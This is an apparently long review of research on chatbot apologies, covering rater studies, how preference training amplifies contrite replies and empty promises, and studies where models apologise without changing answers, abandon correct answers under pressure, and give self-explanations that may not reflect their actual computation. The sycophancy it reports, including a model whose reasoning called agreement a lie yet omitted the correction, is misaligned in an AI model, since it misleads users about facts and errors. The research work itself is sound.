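In the closest experiment, Ashktorab and colleagues compared rote, explanatory and empathic apologies to the fictional user Alice. They registered their analysis plan in advance and recruited 195 people. They treated the first 20 as a pilot and excluded another 13 for failing the attention check or giving poor responses, which left 162. The analysis covers 1,326 choices, fewer than the 1,458 that nine choices each would give.

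When the chatbot got Alice's reservation time wrong, all three replies ended with the same correction, that the booking was for 6:00 PM New York time. The rote apology only added "I'm sorry" before it. The explanatory one added that the chatbot hadn't accounted for the time zone. The empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and acknowledged that the mix-up might have caused "confusion and inconvenience". For the invented citation, the explanatory apology described a system that generates text from patterns without checking it, and the empathic one mentioned wasted time and doubts about academic honesty.

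Because the researchers held the correction constant, any preference had to come from the words before it. None of the nine apologies contained a promise. All nine included "sorry", so the experiment can't show how raters would have judged a correction alone.

The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. They made three comparisons in each scenario, so they required a p-value below about 0.017 instead of the usual 0.05.

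| Error | Choices | Ranking, most preferred first | Reliable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 1,326 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Wrong reservation time | 438 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | 446 | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | 442 | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

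Of the errors tested, the wrong reservation time is the most like a miscounted date, and people wanted to know what had caused it. After the stereotyped career advice, an explanation did no better than a bare "I'm sorry" (p = 0.333). The chatbot had blamed biases in its training data, which some participants took as an excuse. Some also thought the career advice needed no apology.

People may have had a preference in the invented-citation scenario, even though the result was not statistically significant. They ranked the explanation above the rote apology with a p-value of 0.040, which would have been significant as a single test but not as one of three. Each pair of apologies in a scenario received only about 147 choices, and a percentage based on so few has a standard error of about four points. An experiment of this size would usually miss a true preference of 55%.

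### The reasons people gave

Participants explained each choice in their own words, and two of the researchers sorted the explanations into categories. The table lists the two most common reasons for choosing each apology, along with the reason closest to valuing a promise.

| Apology chosen | Commonest reason | Second reason | Closest to valuing a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Appreciated the explanation (50.66%) | Human-like empathy (16.32%) | Seemed able to correct itself (4.88%) |
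| Empathic | Acknowledged the error's impact (25.69%) | Sincere and warm (24.54%) | Potential for future improvement (4.63%) |
| Rote | Short and direct (61.39%) | Good enough for the situation (15.55%) | None |

Ashktorab and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of participants, but they fit better as shares of choices. For instance, 4.63% is 20 out of 432, and the percentages for the other reasons for choosing the empathic apology fit the same total. If that is right, participants chose the explanatory apology in about 60% of the comparisons that included it, the empathic one in 49%, and the rote one, though only two words long, in 41%.

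None of the apologies contained a promise to improve, so the 4.63% figure does not show that raters care little about improvement. Those who mentioned future improvement had inferred it from an expression of sympathy, and more might have mentioned it if an apology had promised it. The figure does show that raters can prefer an apology without a promise, and that most people who chose the empathic one had other reasons.

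The 61.39% is evidence against adding anything to a reply unless it is useful. People who rejected the longer apologies objected to extraneous information in 18.59% of rejections of the explanatory apology and 13.72% of rejections of the empathic one. "I'll be more careful next time" adds six words and tells the user nothing about the error, so raters who want brevity have good reason to mark it down, and raters who want an explanation don't get one.

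When participants were asked how they would react to each error, about 10% of responses about the reservation and 14% about the citation expressed a belief that the system could learn or improve. One participant thought the reservation error should be enough for the AI to learn not to repeat it, though no apology had suggested this. Raters who believe this might welcome a promise because it confirms what they already believe, even if the chatbot can't learn.

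The researchers recommend "a meaningful commitment to improvement" after biased advice, along with an acknowledgement of the offence and its impact, but they didn't test this. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with their later remark that a customer service bot may reset to a standard configuration for every user, since such a bot couldn't keep that commitment.

### Crowdworkers who wrote the promise themselves

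A few years earlier, developers worried that chatbots apologised too little. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) report that chatbots of the time often responded to criticism of an offensive remark by repeating the offence, attacking the user or changing the subject. The researchers, who worked at Facebook, set out to teach chatbots to respond more politely.

The researchers started with 7,049 conversation fragments that ended in an unacceptable message. One group of crowdworkers wrote objections to these messages, and another group replied to the objections as if they had sent the offending messages. The researchers instructed the second group to be polite and considerate, acknowledge the feedback, avoid argument and move the conversation in a friendlier direction. Other workers then checked whether each reply would lead to a more civil conversation. The researchers kept 7,881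 of the 11,246 replies, each approved by at least two of three checkers.

The instructions didn't ask for a promise, but some people wrote one anyway. "I will be more" appears in about 2% of the replies, and "I will reflect on" in about another 2%. "I am sorry" appears in 9%. Excluding very common words such as "the", "careful" was the 41st most frequent word in these replies, compared with 265th in a set of ordinary conversations. Many people evidently think a civil response to criticism includes a promise about the future, though most of these replies didn't contain those phrases.

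The researchers then trained two language models on the replies, one with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 345 million. Both are tiny by current standards. When users criticised an offensive message, about 90% of the trained models' responses counted as apologies, compared with 19.2% for the larger model before this training. (The category also included replies that took the criticism well without saying sorry.)

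The promise "I'll be more careful next time" appears word for word in the sample conversations. In one, a speaker describes labradors as nice companions whose meat cooks well, and the other says they are scared. The larger model replies that it didn't mean to scare them and will be more careful next time. At the same point, the crowdworker replied "sorry for that". In another sample, someone objects to a question about evading taxes, and the smaller model makes the same promise. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often the models made the promise.

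The models were also far more repetitive than the people they learned from. The larger model's five most common replies made up over four fifths of its responses to criticism, and all five contained "I'm sorry, I", a sequence found in only 2% of the human replies. This was partly because the text generation method searched for highly probable wording, and Ung and colleagues expected other methods to give more variety. Still, a phrase that few human replies contained had become part of the model's usual response before any reward model was involved.

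Human evaluators were asked which reply would lead to a more civil conversation. They chose the larger trained model over its original version 83% of the time, and over a version that changed the subject 81% of the time. But the original version sometimes answered criticism with lines such as "I think you're a loser", so almost any courteous reply would have been preferred to it. The comparison with the crowdworkers' replies is more informative because those were already courteous. Evaluators preferred the trained model in 58% of those comparisons, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

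The same evaluators judged which reply they would prefer in a long conversation. The larger model beat its original version by 61% to 39% and lost to the human replies by 53% to 47%, but neither difference was reliable. There was no sign that apologising made the model less engaging. But the study didn't compare an apology containing a promise with the same apology without one, so its results can't show that evaluators cared about the promise.

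Ung and colleagues acknowledged that they had changed how the models responded to criticism but had not made them learn from it, so a model would repeat an offence after promising to reflect on it. They hoped that gracious replies would encourage users to give more feedback, which developers might later use to improve the model.

### What preference data rewarded in 2023

The crowdworkers in *SaFeRDialogues* wrote replies for models to imitate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training, to find out what raters rewarded. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a false belief.

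The researchers used GPT-4 to label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more concise or friendlier. They fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these labels. The model added up the weights of the features on which the replies differed and converted the sum into a probability, much as the Bradley–Terry formula converts a difference in reward. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, nearly matching the roughly 72% achieved by a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

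The presence or absence of any one feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

This result helps to explain why raters would like a reply that opens with "You're right" when a user objects to the answer 44, because that opening agrees with her. But "My answer was wrong" agrees with her just as clearly. A preference for agreement would therefore favor both replies over one that defends 44, but it would not favor adding a promise. The 23 features included empathy, politeness and friendliness, but not apologies, admissions of fault or promises. If raters did like promises, the analysis would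 have attributed their effect to another feature or missed it.

In a second experiment in the paper, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreement still scored higher 45% of the time.

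The comparison was somewhat unfair because the researchers generated 4,096 agreeable replies to each prompt and picked the best. The corrections also addressed the user's mistake, not the chatbot's. Even so, the result fits the preference for explanations in the reservation scenario. Raters readily prefer a more elaborate reply to a bare correction, but less so when the correction includes an explanation. A developer who wants training to preserve plain corrections might therefore do better to add a true explanation of the error than an expression of regret.

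### A taste for warmth, and objections to it

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style. He contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One is blunt, with advice to practise, sleep and "stop overthinking it". The other is warmer, beginning "That sounds really stressful" and suggesting one practice run. Lambert credits preference training with producing the warm and engaging answers that users now expect.

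That makes it plausible that raters would reward "I'm so sorry", but a reply can be warm without making a promise. The warm reply about the presentation recognises the user's difficulty and gives her something to do, but it doesn't promise anything. A chatbot could correct a date in the same way: "That's an annoying mistake when you're planning a move. There are 45 days, so check any other dates I gave you."

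Raters also differ in how much warmth they want. In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, people who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, while those who didn't were more likely to choose the rote one. Those who most wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour favoured explanations. Some people rejected empathic apologies as patronising, grovelling or uncannily human, though each complaint accounted for less than 3% of rejections.

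Participants who thought chatbots had less ability to feel, plan or tell right from wrong were more likely to choose the empathic apology. This is harder to explain if people like empathic apologies because they mistake chatbots for people. The researchers suggest that social cues may matter more to users who see less of a mind behind them. If so, telling users that a chatbot has no feelings might not make them like "I'm so sorry" any less. The same might be true of telling them that it has no memory, but a promise, unlike sympathy, raises the practical question of whether the chatbot can keep it, and the study gives no evidence on that.

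These differences matter because a standard reward model combines everyone's choices. Suppose 60 of 100 raters pick the contrite reply 70% of the time, and the other 40 pick it 32.5% of the time. Overall, the contrite reply wins 55% of comparisons. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would score contrite replies slightly higher in general, even though 40% of raters usually preferred the alternative. The chatbot would then offer more contrition to everyone, unless the conversation gave some clue about which kind of user was present.

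The rater may be a language model rather than a person. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for methods that train directly on preferences now contain judgements by a strong language model. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, which would help the 25-word contrite reply whatever its extra words were. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers took the preferred replies from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. If the larger model promised improvement more often, training on those pairs could encourage promises even though no person or model had judged them.

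### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Even a weak preference can have a large effect on what a chatbot writes. Suppose raters choose the contrite reply over the plain correction 55% of the time. The number is hypothetical, but it is within the range that Sharma and colleagues found for single features. The Bradley–Terry formula turns it into a difference in reward:

r(contrite) − r(plain) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

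The developer now trains the chatbot to earn more reward. Training for reward alone would push the chatbot towards whichever reply scored highest, however small its lead, and could damage its other abilities. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the standard version that Lambert sets out, training maximises

average reward − β × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of replies have moved from the old ones, and β is a coefficient that the developer chooses. The smaller β is, the further the model can move. Lambert derives the best possible solution:

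new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With only two candidate replies, Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves a simple rule for the odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

Suppose the chatbot starts out giving the contrite reply 20% of the time and the plain correction 80% of the time, so the odds of contrition are 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.20 by a β of 0.1 gives an exponent of about 2, and raising e to the unrounded exponent gives 7.44. The odds rise to 0.25 × 7.44, or 1.86, which is a probability of about 65%. The contrite reply becomes more than three times as common, even though raters preferred it in only 55 of every 100 comparisons.

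The result depends heavily on both numbers. The next table keeps the starting point at 20%.

| Raters who choose the contrite reply | Share after training, β = 0.1 | Share after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 52% | 36% | 23% |
| 55% | 65% | 27% |
| 60% | 94% | 36% |

The first row shows that the same training would nearly eliminate the contrite reply if raters slightly disliked it. A developer therefore needs to know quite accurately what raters prefer, because a difference of a few percentage points determines whether contrite replies become usual or rare.

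The calculation would be the same if raters preferred the apologetic reply only for "That was my mistake" and were indifferent to "I'll be more careful next time". The promise would still rise from 20% to 65% because it appears in the same reply. If the developer included a third candidate with the admission but no promise, the two apologetic replies would earn equal reward, and training would not favour the one with the promise. So promises can become more common because the model seldom writes a good apology without one.

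In actual training, a model has an enormous number of possible replies, the reward model makes mistakes, and developers may stop well before reaching the best solution. Methods that train directly on the raters' choices aim at the same solution, but Lambert notes that they can make both the chosen and the rejected reply less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls more.

Sharma and colleagues also found that training doesn't always strengthen a preference. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed. Earlier training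 could also contribute to promises, since the Facebook models readily learned them from examples.

Another common form of training rewards answers that software can check. A checker that looked only for the number 45 would give the contrite reply and the plain correction the same score, so this training would neither encourage the promise nor remove it. Any habit the chatbot had learned from raters' preferences could remain.

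### What one session can't show

Two versions of a chatbot might both miscount the days and reply "I'll be more careful next time," though only one saves the tenant's correction and uses it the next day. A rater who reads the two conversations sees the same words, so she has no reason to score them differently. A reward model that receives only those words must also give both replies the same score. More raters would make that score more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect whether the chatbot will keep its promise.

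This makes the data lopsided. The rater feels any pleasure from a promise before choosing a reply, but any disappointment comes in a later session. Suppose the promise adds 0.20 to a reply's reward when a rater reads it, and breaking it later does the user 0.50 worth of harm on the same scale. If the chatbot breaks half its promises, the average harm is 0.25, and the promise is worth −0.05 overall. With β at 0.1, training on a reward that included the later harm would lower the probability of the contrite reply from 20% to about 13%. Training on a reward based on the first session alone would raise it to 65%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how raters could judge every conversation carefully and still train the chatbot to make promises that leave users worse off.

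Experiments can also fail to test whether a chatbot keeps its promise. In the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, Alice thanked the chatbot whichever apology the participant had chosen, and the conversation ended without her asking about another reservation. The evaluators of the Facebook models judged how a reply would affect the conversation, but they didn't see whether the model kept its promise in the next one.

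Raters would catch some broken promises if developers let them continue the conversation before choosing between replies. If the chatbot has promised to use code for other date calculations in the conversation, the rater can ask for one and reward the chatbot if it does so. She can't check a promise about "next time" if that means tomorrow. When raters can continue the conversation, limited commitments therefore have an advantage in training as well as in honesty. Raters who stop at the first reply might well prefer "I'll be more careful", because it sounds more generous and they will never see the chatbot break the promise.

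### Testing the promise by itself

An experiment could show what raters think of the promise by changing only that sentence. Every reply would begin with the same correction: "My answer was wrong. There are 45 days between 3 March and 17 April." One version would stop there. Another would add "I'll be more careful next time", and a third would add "Thanks for catching that", which is friendly but commits the chatbot to nothing. Without the third version, raters who preferred the promise might only have liked the friendlier ending. A fourth version could promise to use code for the rest of the conversation.

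The researchers would also vary what they told raters about memory. They would tell one group nothing, as apparently happened in the published comparisons. They would tell a second group that the chatbot keeps nothing after the conversation ends, and a third that it saves corrections and can use them later. Each rater should belong to only one group, since raters would remember a notice they had already read.

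If raters liked the promise no better than the thanks, developers could replace the promise with thanks without lowering ratings. If raters preferred the promise by the same margin in every group, they would probably be treating it as a courtesy, as the tourist treated the waiter's assurance. If the preference shrank among raters who knew the chatbot would forget, that would suggest the others had taken the promise as information. In that case, training on the usual preference data would reward a false impression, and developers would have good reason to correct for it.

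The experiment would have to be fairly large. An 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 780 independent choices for a single pair of replies. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% between two groups requires nearly 1,600 in each. Choices by the same person aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need more than these figures. The expense would be worthwhile for a developer, because the contrite reply rose to 65% when raters preferred it 55% of the time and stayed at 20% when they preferred it 50% of the time.

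A developer could test its reward model with much less work by scoring the same replies with and without the promise. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations that the Claude 2 reward model was scoring, and the replies it selected were less sycophantic. A developer could instead add a line stating that memory is off and check whether the score for "I'll be more careful next time" falls. If it doesn't, the score doesn't reflect the fact that makes the promise empty, and the developer would need new comparisons by raters who knew about the memory setting.

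Telling raters about the chatbot's lack of memory would still leave them to imagine the consequences. To learn how raters judge a promise after the chatbot has broken it, researchers would have to show them the next day's session, in which the tenant asks for another date and the chatbot again counts March as having 30 days.

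## What an apology tells the user about the error

When a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry, that was my mistake", the tenant can't see how the next day's session will go, so she has only the apology to judge by. She might take it as evidence that the chatbot's earlier answer, 44, was wrong, that it now has a different answer, or that it will get her next date right. A colleague's apology would usually be some evidence of all three, because few people apologise for a sum they still think is correct. Chatbots, however, often apologise and then repeat the same answer.

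### Apologising without changing the answer

A chatbot correctly stated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. When a simulated user objected, it replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The example comes from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a study of 32,340 replies that 14 models gave to objections. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to open models with about seven billion parameters.

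The researchers began with 210 questions on seven subjects, including health, law and history. Each called for a fact, an explanation or advice. Each model answered a question once, and the researchers then tried several objections to that answer in separate conversations. The six kinds of objection included challenges to the truth of the claim, the evidence for it and the model's right to give advice. Each kind had mild, medium and strong wordings. "I don't think that's quite right" is a mild objection to a fact, and "That's completely false" is a strong one.

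Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled whether each reply contained an explicit apology and whether it maintained, softened, dropped or replaced the original claim. A person labelled 320 of the same replies. Their labels matched 97.2% of the time for apologies but only 70.9% of the time for what happened to the claim, largely because it is hard to say when a claim has been softened.

Models apologised in 32.7% of replies. They maintained the original claim in 58.7% of the replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one, an odds ratio of 0.66. With so many replies, chance can't explain the difference, but a user can infer very little from a single apology. Models changed their claim in some way in 35% of all replies, compared with 41% of those with an apology and 32% of those without. A user would learn far more by checking whether the number had changed.

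The user's tone made more difference to the apology. Models apologised after 22.5% of mild objections, 33.1% of medium ones and 42.4% of strong ones, but Alnasser and colleagues report no corresponding rise in revised claims. If the tenant writes "that's completely false", she is more likely to get an apology than if she objects politely to the same error.

An apology was also poor evidence that the first answer had been wrong. Two other language models rated about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions correct. The researchers don't report how often the models apologised on factual questions alone. If that rate was close to the overall rate, at least seven in eight of those apologies followed a correct answer, even if the models apologised for every wrong one. The proportion is so high because the researchers objected to every answer. The tenant objects because she has counted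 the days on a calendar, and her count is much better evidence that 44 is wrong than anything the chatbot says afterwards.

Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 each kept their claim more than 85% of the time when they apologised. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B backed away from their claims in most of their apologies, but they did so in roughly 60% of all their replies, so the apology may have added little information even for these models.

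### Hostility after an apology

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), Zeng, Hasan and He report that users were less calm after a chatbot apologised. One would expect them to be calmer if apologies usually came with a repair. They analysed 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. They detected hostile messages in two ways, with a list of word patterns (such as insults, threats and attempts to override a model's rules) and with the harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation software.

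On the first measure, a hostile message followed 3.16% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies. After the researchers allowed for refusals, the length of the reply and its place in the conversation, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology on the first measure and 2.19 times as high on the second. Part of this association arises because users who are already hostile tend to stay hostile. Allowing for hostility in the user's previous message reduced the two ratios to 1.25 and 1.64. The association ran in the same direction in 20 of the 23 models that had enough data.

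Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Across 24 models, those that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. Both findings can be true. Suppose a well-trained model apologises in 20% of its replies, and hostility follows 1.5% of its apologies and 1% of its other replies. A less well-trained model apologises in only 5% of its replies, and hostility follows 4.5% of its apologies and 3% of its other replies. For each model, hostility is 50% more common after an apology than after other replies, yet the well-trained model receives hostility after 1.1% of all its replies and the less well-trained model after about 3.1%.

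Zeng and colleagues think a model's rate of apology reflects how well its developers trained it to behave. They think better-trained models apologise politely, attract calmer users and frustrate them less. The data fit the claim about frustration better than the claim about calmer users, because the rate of apology did not correlate with hostility in users' first messages, before the model had replied.

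The researchers suggest that a loop explains the rise within conversations. Training on raters' preferences may teach a model to appease users with a short apology instead of fixing the problem, which annoys them further. In a sample of 53 genuine apologies, 56.6% came with a refusal or some other non-answer. But the association was just as strong when the researchers excluded refusals, and it was no stronger in models that apologised more often.

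A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer both prompts the apology and angers the user, who might have been just as angry after a plain correction. The researchers controlled for refusals and for attempts to break the model's rules, but not for whether the answer was wrong. They make no causal claim, and they say that testing the loop would take an experiment that varied the apology.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor of a student's continued engagement, and suggests that apologies restore trust in the conversation. But the apology may not be why students continue, since a student who has just caught ChatGPT in an error has to keep going to get the right answer, whether or not it apologised.

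### Apologising for a right answer and giving it up

The Berlin Wall apology was confusing, but it left the user with the right year. It is worse for a chatbot to agree that a correct answer was wrong and replace it with a false one.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked only "Are you sure?" When users asserted something false, the models changed 15% to 34% of their answers, and 13% to 27.5% of correct judgements became incorrect.

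These rates rise a great deal when the user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user with a firm false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The simulated user argued for up to 25 turns and chose each argument in response to the last reply. *SPINE* counted a collapse only when the tested model asserted the false belief as a general truth. The table covers 100 questions, and its last two columns include the cases in which the tested model never gave the correct answer.

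| Model | Never gave the correct answer | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

Few users will argue about a date for 25 turns. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed script of four follow-up messages from a 2025 benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on only 20% of the questions. In the full version, emotional appeals did the most harm, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

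A model can also withdraw a right answer without offering another. In the data from Alnasser and colleagues, 15.1% of replies did this, while only 1.5% replaced the claim. One model recommended common painkillers for frequent migraines, then apologised and said only that it was not authorised to give medical advice. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) counts the two separately and warns that merging them can reverse the result of a comparison. The distinction also matters to the user, because if a chatbot withdraws 45, the tenant knows that she still needs an answer, but if it switches to 46, she may act on it.

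Objections also lead models to repair real errors. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave multiple-choice questions to four small open models and answered every choice with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had room to reason at length, it gave up 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When it had to reply briefly, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and gained nothing. Lee's formula for the net effect is:

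change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Objecting to every answer raises a chatbot's accuracy only if a, the share of answers that were right at first, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B, this threshold is about 76%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so its accuracy rose. A chatbot with the same c and k that initially got 80% of date sums right would lose about two percentage points.

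Even a changed answer is only moderate evidence that the first one was wrong. About 62% of Qwen3-4B's changes corrected a wrong answer and 38% replaced a right one, not counting switches from one wrong answer to another. Larger models may do better. Aamir and Bin Adil tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the smallest lost 5.0 right answers for every wrong answer it corrected, while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, lost 0.7.

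The wording was an even weaker sign of error than the change of answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model that Ook Lee tested, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it gave up only 19.7% of its right answers. Users can learn almost nothing from a concession that appears in most replies whether or not the answer changes.

### Whether the stated cause is true

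An explanation such as "March has 31 days and I counted 30" looks more informative than "I'm so sorry", and raters tend to like such explanations. But it helps the tenant only if it is true.

A chatbot's explanation of its error may not reflect what caused it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, with the answer already in its input. That computation may draw on whatever caused the answer, or it may build a plausible story from the answer alone, and a reader can't tell which from the transcript. People's accounts of their own mistakes aren't entirely reliable either. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons that had not influenced their choices.

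Research on arithmetic gives a more specific reason. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B adds by running several computations in parallel, each ambiguous alone. One gives the same result for 4, 9, 14 and 19, and another determines which is right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models handle the units, tens and hundreds largely independently, and probably carry digits by a separate mechanism. Neither process resembles column addition or counting days on a calendar. If a chatbot produced 44 in one go, there may have been no step at which it "counted" the days in March. But if it wrote out its working and gave March 30 days, the tenant can see the error that the explanation describes.

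Without visible working, other causes explain the answer of 44 just as well. The chatbot might have added 28 and 17 wrongly, or it might have left out both the first and last days. In that case, every answer would be one day too low, including those the tenant would skip because of the stated cause.

The tenant can test the explanation by changing the question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this method to explanations of model behaviour. If the stated cause is real, removing it should change how often the error occurs. In the paper's example, a model traced each step of a short program correctly but then gave the wrong range for the program's output about 87% of the time. The tenant could open a new session and ask for the number of days from 2 April to 20 April, which doesn't involve March. The answer is 18. If the chatbot repeatedly answers 17, the length of March was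 not the problem, or at least not all of it.

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which allows a partial check on what they say afterwards. Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning at the moment a model gave in to a false belief, and found that it still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and planned to add a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, but "I was mistaken" is still a poor description of a case like that.

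Self-criticism that sounds thorough can still be a matter of style. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short handwritten answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and most of the models usually attributed it to an adult. Lee then revealed the right ages and asked for an explanation, collecting 603 in total. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate model when it had no information about where the texts came from, with 23% right and a stated confidence of 88%.

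A model that makes more errors has more errors to admit, so that contrast alone shows little. GPT-4o is a better comparison because it was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek. It was right 25% of the time but mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 explanations, while DeepSeek's explanations sounded far more apologetic. Lee's study used only three texts and counted words, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek's explanations were false. Each session was separate, so no explanation could have improved a later answer.

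"I should have checked" is harder to test than a claim about March because it describes the chatbot's own conduct or state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' reports about their own state changed when the researchers reframed the situation, even though the state stayed the same.

An explanation can still be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe what caused the error. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people who read a model's explanation were better at predicting how it would answer a related question, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed that question. "March has 31 days and I counted 30" could help the tenant in the same way if the chatbot does tend to get sums across the end of March wrong, whatever the actual cause. She should treat it as a suggestion about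 where to look first.

### When an apology would be evidence

Magnus and colleagues accept that apologies from a better system could carry information. For that, a chatbot would have to apologise much more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Suppose half of users' objections are justified. If the chatbot apologised after 90% of the justified objections and 5% of the others, an apology would raise the chance that it had been wrong from 50% to about 95%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 10%. If the two rates were instead 39% and 30%, roughly what Alnasser and colleagues' figures imply for changed and unchanged claims, an apology would raise the chance only to 57%.

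The strength of the apology would also have to depend on the fault and not on the user's temper, which made a large difference in the data from Alnasser and colleagues.

Current models seem to have the most trouble declining to apologise. Chatbots openly resisted the user's objection in only 2.3% of the replies in that study. A chatbot can stand by an answer without being rude. When a user called one chatbot's statement about the length of a US presidential term baseless, it acknowledged the user's scepticism, cited Article II of the Constitution and repeated that the term is four years.

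To do this reliably, a model must be able to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Ook Lee tried to make Qwen3-4B keep its answers only where a predictor based on the model's internal activity predicted they were correct. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the predictor would rate the right one higher about 81% of the time. But accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 with perfect knowledge of which answers were right. Instructing the model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

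A chatbot can check a date sum by running it in code before it replies, so it doesn't have to rely on self-knowledge. If the user has objected to a correct answer of 45, the chatbot can say that it ran the sum again and got the same number. Whether it apologises would then depend on the result of the check rather than the complaint. To test this, a developer could object to equal numbers of right and wrong answers in identical words and compare how often the chatbot apologises for each. Repeating the test in angrier words would show whether the tone of the complaint changes these rates.

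## Whether promises restore trust, and what repeated errors do to it

A chatbot's apology may increase a user's trust even if it tells her very little about the error. Trust repair is anything a person or machine says or does to win back trust after a failure, and apologies and promises are common forms of it. Experiments often combine the two, which makes it hard to tell which one had an effect. One of the clearest attempts to separate them did not involve machines.

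### Promises between people

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people, nearly all aged 22 or under, play a game for money. In each round, participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. Participants thought the partner was another player, but the researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance. The partner returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2, and $9 in each of rounds 3 to 7. Participants who kept their $6 still learned what the partner would have returned.

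Before round 3, some participants received a handwritten apology in which the partner admitted having "screwed up" and said they were "very sorry". Others received a promise, "I will always return $9 every round", and the rest received both messages or neither. The table shows how many percentage points each message alone added to the chance that a participant would pass the money. The last column is an estimate of where behaviour would eventually settle.

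| Message before round 3 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |

The promise had a large effect, but it disappeared by round 6 because the participants who had received no message were passing the money too. By then they had seen the partner return $9 several times. None of the apology's effects was statistically reliable.

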